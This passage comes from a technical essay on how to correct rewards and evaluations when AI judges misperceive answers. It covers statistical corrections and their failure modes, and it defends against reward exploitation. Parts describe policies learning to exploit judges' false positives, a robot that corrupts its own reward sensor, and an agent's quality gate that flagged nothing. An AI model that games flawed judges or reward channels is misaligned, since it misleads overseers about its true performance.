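Some training methods don't rescale rewards in this way. With these, the surrogate acts like a larger step size, because it raises the average difference in reward between accurate and inaccurate answers from 0.6 to 1. Correcting rewards with an inverted confusion matrix is called a backward correction. A forward correction changes the weight of each update instead. One version uses the verdict minus the sensitivity as the weight, so it requires only one of the two error rates. This weight averages 0 for accurate answers and −0.6 for inaccurate ones, which is the same 0.6 difference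 that uncorrected verdicts give. As long as the error rates are constant, uncorrected verdicts and both corrections push the policy in the same direction on average.

The correction matters more when the verdict is only part of the reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of two verdicts, one on accuracy and one on a feature that the judge always perceives correctly, and each is worth 1. Without a correction, the policy gains 0.6 on average by making an answer accurate but 1 by adding the other feature. The surrogate makes the two gains equal.

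It also matters when the judge's error rates differ between answers to the same question. In the earlier example where fluency misled the evaluator, an inaccurate answer earned 0.4 more if it was fluent. Applying the surrogate formula separately to fluent and plain answers gives these rewards:

| Kind of answer | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Reward if marked accurate | Reward if marked inaccurate |
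|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.111 | −1.111 |
| Plain | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.200 | −0.133 |

Accurate answers of either kind now earn 1 on average and inaccurate ones earn 0, so fluency no longer earns a bonus. To do this, the developer has to suspect fluency in advance and measure the error rates for each kind of answer.

### Combining verdicts with labels

Suppose that, besides the 1,000 answers with verdicts, a developer has a random sample of 200 answers from the same source with both verdicts and true labels. Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled sample to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it:

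estimate = share marked accurate in the unlabelled set − average of (verdict − truth) in the labelled set

If the labelled sample has exactly the expected proportions, the estimate is 0.78 − (0.78 − 0.80) = 0.80. The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it never divides by J. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen formula and with a tuned version:

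estimate = true share in the labelled set + λ × (share marked accurate in the unlabelled set − share marked accurate in the labelled set)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned method. With n unlabelled and m labelled answers, the estimate is most precise when λ is n / (n + m) times the learned gap between the two verdicts. In the running example, that is 1,000 / 1,200 × 0.559 = 0.466. The formula includes the learned gap so that extra "accurate" verdicts raise the estimate by no more than they are worth on average.

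The next table compares the methods. In the last column, half of the labelled answers are accurate, perhaps because the developer collected equal numbers of each category, but the judge's error rates are unchanged.

| Method | Estimate with a random labelled sample | 95% margin of error | Estimate if half of the labelled answers are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 0.78 | ±0.026 | 0.78 |
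| Labels alone | 0.80 | ±0.055 | 0.50 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 | ±0.089 | 0.80 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.80 | ±0.058 | 0.68 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.80 | ±0.047 | 0.59 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random labelled sample, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise in large samples as the Rogan–Gladen formula, and that the tuned version is the most precise of all. In the table, the tuned estimate uses 200 labels and is about as precise as an estimate from 278 labels alone. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, it would only be as precise as an estimate from about 301 labels.

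The last column shows why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula. It depends only on the judge's error rates, while the other corrections also need the labelled set to have the same share of accurate answers as the unlabelled set. In their simulations, they kept the true share at 0.5 in the unlabelled set and varied it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the labelled set, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. I would therefore use the tuned method if the labels are a fresh random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen formula otherwise.

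Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Both judged this task poorly, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46. With a tenth of the votes used as labels, the 90% intervals had an average width of 0.27–0.30 for the tuned method, 0.35–0.44 for the untuned one and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. They did not report intervals from the labels alone, but the usual formula for a proportion gives a width of about 0.24–0.26 for the 41 to 49 labelled votes in each comparison. The judges therefore seem to have added little or no precision here.

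### Correcting an estimated effect

Estimating what accuracy is worth, and not just how common it is, means relating verdicts to scores. Social scientists have the same problem when a language model labels their data and they want to know how the labelled feature affects something else. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, derive a correction for cases where errors are rare. For a single yes-or-no feature, it amounts to

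corrected effect = estimated effect × (1 + false positives as a share of all items / [p(1 − p)])

where p is the share of items that receive the label. In the running example, 6% of all answers are false positives, so the learned gap of 0.559 rises to 0.559 × (1 + 0.06 / 0.1716) = 0.755. That is closer to 1, but errors are too common in this example for the formula to remove the whole bias. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome and that false positives and false negatives roughly cancel in total.

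Battaglia and colleagues applied the correction to about 1.27 million American job advertisements from January 2022. A classifier had labelled each one as offering remote work or not. In a test on 4,050 advertisements, 1.0% were false positives and 0.8% were false negatives. The researchers estimated the link between remote work and the logarithm of the advertised wage within each occupation. The correction raised the average size of the coefficient from 0.226 to 0.337, and only 17.3% of the uncorrected coefficients fell inside the corrected 95% intervals.

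A 1% error can have such a large effect because remote work is rare in many occupations. If only 2% of an occupation's advertisements have the label, and 1% of all its advertisements are false positives, half of the labels are wrong, and the formula raises the coefficient by about half. However, nobody knows the true coefficients in these data. If false positives are less common in occupations with little remote work, a correction based on the overall rate would be too large.

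A simulation by Battaglia and colleagues gives stronger support. They created 25,000 items with a known true effect of 2 and mislabelled 1.2% of them. The resulting bias was only about 0.05, but with so much data the 95% intervals were so narrow that they contained the true effect only about 5% of the time. After a correction based on 1,000 human labels, they contained it close to 95% of the time. Regression calibration, the fitting method described earlier, did poorly in the same test. Its intervals were too narrow because they are usually calculated as if the labelled sample were similar in size to the full dataset.

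Another option is to estimate the true features and their effects together, which Battaglia and colleagues tried on time-use diaries from 916 chief executives. They used the diaries to build an index of each executive's behaviour and related it to the company's sales. With the full diaries, the usual method and the joint method both gave a coefficient of 0.40. With only a tenth of each diary, the usual method gave 0.21 and the joint method gave 0.44. Because the two methods agree on the full diaries, 0.40 can serve as a reference for judging the estimates from partial diaries. No such reference is available for the job advertisements.

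If errors depend on the outcome, the correction has to model that dependence. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, do so with maximum likelihood. For each unlabelled item, they add up the probability of the data over every possible true category:

P(outcome and verdict) = sum, over all true categories, of P(true category) × P(outcome given true category) × P(verdict given true category and outcome)

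Labelled items contribute only the term for their known category. The method then finds the effect and error rates that make all the data most probable. Because the last factor includes the outcome, it can represent a judge that is more lenient towards answers with high scores.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested corrections in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 items, 100 to 400 labels and classifiers that were right about 73% of the time. When a feature's errors were related to the outcome, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Maximum likelihood recovered the true effect on average. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing true categories many times and pools the results, did too, but less precisely. When the classifier mislabelled the outcome instead of a feature, only maximum likelihood gave consistent estimates.

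TeBlunthuis and colleagues also used a real classifier, Perspective, to label 448,000 online comments as toxic or not. It was right 92% of the time, but it disproportionately marked comments as toxic if they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when Perspective's labels were used, but not when human labels were used. The maximum likelihood method also worked on these data, using 10,000 human labels. But the developer has to specify what the errors depend on, and the method becomes less effective if an important variable is missing. They recommend checking first whether the human labels alone can answer the question.

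### Adding errors on purpose

Simulation-extrapolation requires a confusion matrix but no true labels for the data at hand. The researcher makes the errors worse by known amounts, records how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to zero error. For example, when only the evaluator misreads answers, the learned gap is 0.6. Passing the perceived labels through the same confusion matrix a second time lowers the gap to 0.36, and a third pass lowers it to 0.216.

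The researcher wants the gap after zero passes. A curve that shrinks by the same factor with each pass gives the correct answer, 1. A quadratic curve through the three points gives 0.936, and a straight line through the first two gives 0.84. The result therefore depends on the curve, and in more complicated models the right one is usually unknown. TeBlunthuis and colleagues consider the method powerful but unnecessarily complicated when human labels are available.

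### What repeated readings reveal

Sometimes nobody can supply true labels. Repeated readings can then replace them if the errors in each reading are independent.

Two readings are enough to correct for classical error in a quantity. Suppose a judge rates the accuracy of every answer twice on a continuous scale. Because the errors are independent, the covariance between the readings equals the variance of true accuracy, and the correlation between them is the reliability. If the correlation is 0.6, a learned weight of 0.6 on perceived accuracy implies a true weight of 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. Averaging the two readings also raises the reliability to 0.75. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, this would lower the undeserved weight on length from 0.235 to 0.154.

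For a yes-or-no category, two readings of each answer by the same judge show only how often it marks answers as accurate and how often its two verdicts agree. Those two numbers are too few to solve for the true share of accurate answers, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. A third reading makes it possible to solve for all three.

Let p be the share marked accurate and subtract it from every verdict. Let c be the average product of two readings of the same answer, and t the average product of all three. If the errors are independent within each true category, then

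c = π(1 − π) × J²

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J³

where π is the true share. It follows that J² = (t / c)² + 4c. In the running example, c would be 0.0576 and t would be −0.0207, so J² = 0.1296 + 0.2304 = 0.36 and J = 0.6. Dividing t by c and J gives 1 − 2π = −0.6, so π = 0.8. The specificity and sensitivity then follow from p. No one has labelled a single answer. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which J is −0.6 and only 20% of answers are accurate, so the developer has to assume that the judge is better than chance.

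When several judges categorize the same items, statisticians often use an iterative method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It first guesses each item's true category, for example by majority vote, and uses these guesses to estimate every judge's confusion matrix. It then uses the matrices to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each category, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle.

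The three readings must make their mistakes independently. If they always contained the same mistakes, the equations above would give a J of 1 and a true share of 0.78.

In their game experiments, Wang and colleagues used a simpler form of this idea to estimate the confusion matrix. They took the most common reward for each situation and action as the true one, then counted how often other rewards appeared. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) also share information between similar situations. They train a network to predict how likely each range of observed rewards is, and treat the most likely range as the true one. In tests with artificially corrupted rewards, their methods had the best result, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best alternative. The corruption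 in these tests had the form that the methods assume. If a particular kind of bad answer nearly always looked good, its most common reward would be wrong.

### The same question twice

Survey researchers have used repeated questions to measure how often people's choices fail to match their preferences. In a conjoint survey, people choose between two profiles, such as election candidates with randomly assigned attributes. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, replicated eight published studies in thirteen surveys with 9,472 participants. People who saw the same pair of profiles twice, moments apart, chose the same profile only about 75% of the time.

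Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference but sometimes gives the opposite answer. If this happens with a constant probability e, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.75

Solving for the error rate e gives about 0.146, so sensitivity and specificity are both 0.854 and J is 0.707. An attribute that truly changes the share of choices by 10 percentage points appears to change it by about 7, and dividing by J restores the 10. Two readings are enough because the model has only one error rate. Clayton and colleagues note that correction often strengthens a result but can also weaken it or reverse its sign. Correcting for a constant error rate couldn't weaken or reverse a result, so in those cases the rate must vary with the attributes.

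Repeated comparisons are harder to interpret when they are used to train a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, inconsistent choices are evidence that two answers are close in value. An evaluator who picks answer A 85% of the time because it is somewhat better will, if asked twice, choose the same answer both times about 75% of the time. Repetition alone therefore doesn't show whether the choices against A were mistakes, and a correction that assumed they were would exaggerate the difference in value between the answers.

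### Combining judges

Repeated readings can also improve the verdicts themselves. The next table assumes three independent readings, each with the running example's error rates.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading accepts it | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| At least two of three accept it | 0.972 | 0.784 | 0.756 |
| All three accept it | 0.729 | 0.973 | 0.702 |

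The majority rule has the highest J, but requiring all three verdicts to be positive reduces the false positive rate from 30% for a single verdict to 2.7%. That may be worth the extra false negatives when a policy could learn to exploit false positives. Averaging the three verdicts leaves the expected difference between accurate and inaccurate answers at 0.6 but cuts the variance due to judging errors to a third. A developer could apply the surrogate formula to this average, which would offset much of the noise the formula adds.

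Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of this kind, made up of three frontier models, to check rubric grading. Using such a panel for every training reward would take a lot of compute, because the policy produces many answers and each may have many criteria.

Repeating the same judge is simpler but may help much less. Suppose that a judge accepts 20% of inaccurate answers every time and accepts the rest 12.5% of the time, for an overall false positive rate of 30%. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over nine judgments would lower this rate to about 10%. Here it would fall only to about 20%, because voting removes the occasional mistakes but not the consistent ones. The remaining false positives are also the ones that a policy can exploit most reliably. Combining different judges would help if they wrongly accepted different answers.

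### Requirements and costs

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Cost in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen formula | Sensitivity and specificity | The judge has the same error rates on the new answers | Rises by a factor of 1/J², plus uncertainty about the error rates |
| Surrogate reward | Confusion matrix, separately for each relevant kind of answer | Within each kind, errors depend only on the true category | Number of samples needed grows with 1/J² |
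| Tuned prediction-powered inference | Random labelled sample | Labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source | No higher than with labels alone in large samples |
| Correction for rare false positives | False positive share from a labelled sample | Errors are rare, unrelated to the outcome and roughly cancel in total | Small when errors are rare |
| Maximum likelihood | Labelled sample with verdicts and outcomes | The error model includes everything that affects the errors | Higher for inaccurate judges and complex error models |
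| Simulation-extrapolation | Confusion matrix | The chosen curve is right | Grows with the distance of extrapolation |
| Two readings of a quantity | Repeated ratings | Errors are independent and average zero | Rises by a factor of 1/reliability² |
| Three readings of a category | Three verdicts per answer | Errors are independent within each true category, and J is positive | Rises steeply as J falls |
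| Majority vote | Several verdicts per answer | Judges make different mistakes | Falls, but needs more judging |

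## When is correction impossible or harmful?

A correction can move an estimate further from the truth. In the earlier training example, half of the policy's outputs became inaccurate answers that the judge always marked as accurate. The judge marked 89% of all outputs as accurate, although only 40% were. A developer who had measured the judge's sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.7) before training and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula would get (0.89 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.98. This corrected share is 58 percentage points too high, compared with 49 for the raw share.

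A fresh sample of answers with known true categories would have exposed this mistake. Some other obstacles remain however many labels a developer collects.

### Unknown error rates leave a range

Suppose nobody has measured the judge's error rates, but the developer is confident that its sensitivity is at least 0.8 and its specificity at least 0.6. The judge marks 78% of answers as accurate. The table shows the share of answers that are truly accurate under the most extreme combinations of sensitivity and specificity.

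| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.633 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.780 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.950 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.975 |

Every row fits the verdicts equally well, so the developer knows only that the true share lies between 0.633 and 0.975. Collecting more verdicts would not narrow this range. Economists call this problem partial identification. Bollinger (1996) derived bounds for regressions on a misclassified yes-or-no feature, and Molinari (2008) showed how assumptions about the confusion matrix narrow the possible distributions of the true categories.

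Measuring either error rate helps, but measuring sensitivity helps more here. If the developer learned that sensitivity was exactly 0.9, the range would shrink to 0.760–0.867. Learning that specificity was exactly 0.7 would leave a wider range of 0.686–0.960, because specificity affects only the inaccurate answers, and there are few of those.

Even a wide range can show which of two systems is better. If the judge marks 45% of another system's answers as accurate and has the same error rates for both systems, the true gap is 0.33 / J. Under the developer's assumptions, J is between 0.4 and 1, so the first system is better by between 33 and 82.5 percentage points.

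The uncorrected estimate of an effect is not a safe lower limit, because the error may be slightly differential. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) advises against assuming that error is exactly nondifferential unless the facts of the situation logically imply it. Suppose 52% of accurate answers and 50% of inaccurate ones lead to a good result. With nondifferential error, the running example's judge would shrink this difference from 2 points to 1.1. Now suppose the judge is slightly more lenient when the result is good. It marks 91% of accurate answers as accurate when the result is good and 89% when it is bad. For inaccurate answers, the figures are 31% and 29%. The difference between answers marked accurate and inaccurate then becomes 4.0 points, twice the true one.

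### Weak perception magnifies chance errors

A developer who has measured a weak judge's error rates may still gain nothing by correcting for them. The variance of the corrected share grows with 1/J², so halving J doubles the margin of error, and the judge's noisier verdicts widen it further. The next table applies the earlier variance formula to 1,000 verdicts, with a true share of 0.8, equal sensitivity and specificity, and 100 labelled answers in each category.

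| Youden's J | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.07 |
| 0.6 | ±0.12 |
| 0.4 | ±0.20 |
| 0.2 | ±0.42 |
| 0.1 | ±0.86 |

Every margin of error is wider than the ±0.055 that 200 randomly chosen labels would give without a judge. Estimates of differences between systems are even less reliable. Fiedler shows that when two systems share one set of measured error rates, the variance due to uncertainty about those rates grows with 1/J⁴.

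Fiedler also cites a result by Greiner that a corrected share can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. This happens in the running example, where the raw share is 0.02 too low and its typical error, including chance, is about 0.024. Correcting it with rates estimated from 100 labels per category removes the bias but doubles the typical error to about 0.048. Without labels, though, the developer could not know that the raw share was so close to the true share. Tuned prediction-powered inference avoids the instability by giving the judge less weight as J falls, eventually relying on the labels alone.

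The formula recovers nothing when J is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality gate of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 scripted conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. If a defect is the positive category, the formula's numerator is 0 + specificity − 1, which cannot be above zero. The estimated share of defective conversations is therefore zero or negative for any gate that does better than chance, and undefined if J is zero.

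However, the main cause was the design of the rubric and the gate, not weak perception. In a set of 220 conversations, a language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge's rubric had no category for such problems, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule. In an older set, the gate failed 121 of 381 conversations (32%), all because the agent hadn't responded. Correcting that rate would not have produced an estimate of bad answers.

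The count of 23 defects comes from one analyst, and the scripts favoured difficult conversations, so other deployments may have fewer. Neither limitation affects the finding that the gate flagged nothing. A judge that detected more would not have helped unless the developers had first connected its output to the gate.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

To save on expensive labels, one could measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for the next model. Fiedler tested this with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using its answer key as the truth. The judge read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the error rates on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, which stood in for the existing model, and also applied them to Gemma 3 12B.

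On biology, Gemma was the better model, with an accuracy of 0.766 against 0.718, a difference of +0.048. But Mistral Large, acting as the judge, marked 69.9% of Gemma's answers as correct and 82.6% of Qwen's. It recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models gives

Gemma: (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.383 = 0.245

Qwen: (0.826 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.383 = 0.577

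Fiedler's estimate of the difference was −0.330, with a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194. After correction, the better model therefore appeared much worse, and the interval excluded zero.

The next table gives the accuracy differences (Gemma minus Qwen) for four subjects, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two methods used separate labels for each model. The prediction-powered estimates used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, and the separate Rogan–Gladen estimates used twice as many.

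| Subject | True | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | Tuned prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in every row, and the same was true when Gemma 4 31B was the judge. This is because the specificity terms cancel when the rates are shared, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. The correction therefore keeps the sign and enlarges the difference, which can help only when the raw difference has the right sign and is too small.

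Tuned prediction-powered inference was the only method that got the sign right on biology, with both judges. But the difference it estimated was about three times too large, and three of its four biology intervals (two judges, each with two amounts of labels) excluded the true value. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate rates avoided a confident mistake only because its interval was so wide, from −0.635 to +0.528.

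Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's J across models before sharing error rates. On biology, this check would have worked because the two values clearly differed. On mathematics, the interval around the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave a difference of −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero, between two models that were practically tied. Sharing error rates can bias the comparison even when J is identical. If a judge's sensitivity is 0.05 higher for one model and its specificity 0.05 lower, J is the same for both models, but sharing the rates biases the comparison by 0.05 / J, or about 8 percentage points when J is 0.6.

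The experiment's design may explain part of the low J. A model can choose the right letter after poor reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning is then scored as wrong. This weakens the evidence about how badly these judges perceive, but not the warning about sharing, since a developer could easily measure error rates the same way.

### Errors tied to features

Many methods for cleaning preference data assume that errors are random. RIME, a method for training simulated robots from comparisons, treats a label as unreliable when it strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction. This works well if errors fall on clear cases, where they stand out, but wrong labels are hard to tell from right ones where the reward model's predictions are already uncertain.

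*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on three simulated walking and running tasks, with between 10% and 40% of the labels reversed, either at random or according to features of the pair. The table gives the average final return, a measure of true performance, with 30% of labels reversed.

| Which labels they reversed | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
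|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with the closest predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with the most similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| A mixture of both criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors tied to features did more damage in two of the tasks but not in the walker. Single comparisons are uncertain because each setting had only five runs and standard deviations were often above 100. The clearest failure was in the half-cheetah with 40% of labels reversed, where the return was 309 with random errors but close to zero with the mixture.

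Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove errors. At least one of them beat RIME in 94% of half-cheetah settings, 63% of walker settings and 56% of quadruped settings. If all four methods were equally good, RIME would lose to at least one of the others in 75% of settings, so only the half-cheetah figure is clear evidence against RIME.

Structured errors can do less harm than random ones. When a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart, 46% of its labels were wrong, yet the robot learned far better than with the same share of random errors (a return of −201 against −2,237). Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong preference has little effect on the reward model. A larger model got only 7% of its labels wrong, but the robot learned worse than with 7% random errors (−158 against −22), though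 this result came from a single run.

The earlier remedy, measuring error rates separately for fluent and plain answers, requires many more labels as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of answer, each with its own error rate to measure. No number of labels corrects for a feature that the developer left out of the analysis.

### Wrong keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

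A wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time the policy attempts the question. Suppose half of the questions have wrong keys. On those questions, the checker rejects every correct answer, so its sensitivity is 0. If 40% of the policy's wrong answers match the key, J is −0.4. On the other half, J is 1. The average across all questions is 0.3, which suggests slow but successful learning, even though training still favours a wrong answer on half of them.

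Correcting the reward or the gradient with average error rates can't reverse this, because an accepted answer still earns more than a rejected one on every question. This probably explains a result that Gupta and Joshi highlight, in which a forward correction failed on labels drawn from the model's own errors even with the true error rates.

The result comes from Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems whose answer keys were wrong answers written by the same model. Earlier research had found that such keys did surprisingly little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that many of the keys were actually correct. They removed 16.4% of the problems, leaving 12,769.

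When every remaining key was wrong, the trained model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained on correct keys. It also received 149% more reward on average, presumably because the wrong keys matched what it already tended to produce. When half of the keys were wrong, five modified training algorithms, including a forward correction, did about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3 points worse than GRPO with clean data.

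Unusually, this base model can improve even with random rewards, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other models. In their second experiment, Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones. Correcting the answer keys therefore recovered accuracy that the modified algorithms had not.

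### Judges that err together

Even different judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. The usual formula for n equally correlated votes is

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

Nine judges would be worth two independent votes if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes. In the same study, more elaborate ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between these judges and independent ones. Another study found larger benefits from a method that models the judges' shared biases, but neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning.

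Shared errors also make judges look better than they are if a developer estimates their error rates from three unlabelled readings. Suppose three judges have the running example's error rates, but give one shared verdict on a random 44% of answers and judge the rest independently. The developer would then estimate a J of 0.83 instead of 0.6, and a false positive rate of 12% instead of 30%. The estimated share of accurate answers would still be almost right, at 0.803, so checking that share alone would not reveal the problem. A labelled sample would reveal it by showing how often all three judges accept the same inaccurate answer.

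### When nobody can see the true reward

The remaining obstacles arise when no trustworthy labels exist. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. In some states, the reward the agent observes differs from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and makes it observe the maximum reward.

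Regret is the true reward that an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent must act the same way in both worlds, so the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other.

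The mirror-image solution for three unlabelled readings, in which the judge is worse than chance, is a small case of the same problem.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier. Only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Even so, for some sets of possible worlds, the worst-case regret per step is 1 − 1/q, where q is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. This holds both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for one that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state that seems best. The same observations also fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward, another has the highest, and the observed rewards for both are corrupt.

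The theorem covers the worst case, so an agent with accurate prior beliefs about which states tend to be corrupt could still do well on average. It shows that uncertainty about the reward doesn't protect an agent whose observations can't distinguish a corrupt state from a good one.

Additional information can make correction possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check a corrupt one against. Everitt and colleagues consider decoupled feedback, where the agent can learn about one state while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q states give corrupt information, and the agent can observe each state either from one known to be safe or from more than 2q others, it can learn every true reward, and its regret per step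 falls to zero over time. If q is two, for example, five viewpoints are enough because at least three must give the true reward.

Checking a reward from different places works when the corruption depends on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor. It does not work when the outcome itself misleads every observer. A fluent but false answer may fool evaluators wherever they are, and nine judges with shared errors could all be wrong at once. Adding evaluators also doesn't help when they all see the same incomplete log, because none of them can see what it leaves out.

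If richer information isn't available, an agent can still limit the damage by optimising less. Everitt and colleagues study quantilising, which means choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of taking the best. Under their simplifying assumptions and with a suitable threshold, regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(share of corrupt states))²

This is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are. The method therefore needs good states to greatly outnumber the corrupt ones that look good. A policy that has already learned to produce mostly exploitable errors would not meet this condition.

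### A slightly wrong model of the evaluator

Some corrections interpret feedback through a model of the evaluator, for example a model of what the evaluator believed about each outcome. No such model will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. The learner is given a person's actions and an assumed rule for how people choose actions given their rewards, and it finds the rewards that make those actions most probable.

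They first prove that for any set of observed continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed rule in every state, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two rewards the learner considers. This person strongly prefers exactly the observed actions, but only under certain rewards. Each preference covers such a narrow interval of actions that it barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but it greatly changes how probable the observed actions are.

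Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in precisely this way. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Then

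average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model

Here, the error in the model of the evaluator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving it halves the limit on the squared error in the reward, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit.

Misperception can break the condition. The running example's evaluator, who sometimes misreads both answers in a comparison, picks the better one with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × the Bradley–Terry probability. The chance of picking an answer never falls below 20%, however bad the answer is, so the logarithm of that chance levels off instead of continuing to curve downwards. The error is still moderate in this case (a score difference of 1.05 instead of 2.2), but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be.

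Their experiments are more encouraging. In simple navigation tasks and a moon-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing the game. In every case, a more accurate model of the person gave a more accurate reward, with no sudden failures. But each task had only one unknown reward parameter, and in the main test with real players the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the players' actual behaviour. A model of an evaluator's beliefs about long answers could be wrong in many more ways than the models in these experiments.

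### Which obstacles more labels remove

The table covers labels that give the true category, or the correct key, not further verdicts from the same judge.

| Obstacle | What more true labels achieve |
|---|---|
| Unknown error rates | Reduce the range to an ordinary margin of error |
| Weak perception | Make the correction more precise, but may work better without the judge |
| Error rates from another model | Remove the bias for each labelled model, until that model changes |
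| Errors tied to features | Correct for the features that the developer measures |
| Wrong answer keys | Remove the errors on the questions that people recheck |
| Judges that err together | Reveal the shared errors |
| No trustworthy view of the truth | Nothing, because nobody can supply them |
| Wrong model of the evaluator | Little, unless they also show what the evaluator believed |

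## What should overseers of AI systems measure?

A developer who can get only a few hundred true labels should use them on the policy's own outputs from both the start and the end of training. In the earlier training example, the judge accepted 30% of the policy's inaccurate answers at the start and 88% at the end, and labels from the start alone would have missed this increase. A small audit is enough to detect a change this large. With 50 inaccurate answers from each point, the 95% margin of error on the 58-percentage-point difference is about 16 percentage points.

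### Which outputs to label

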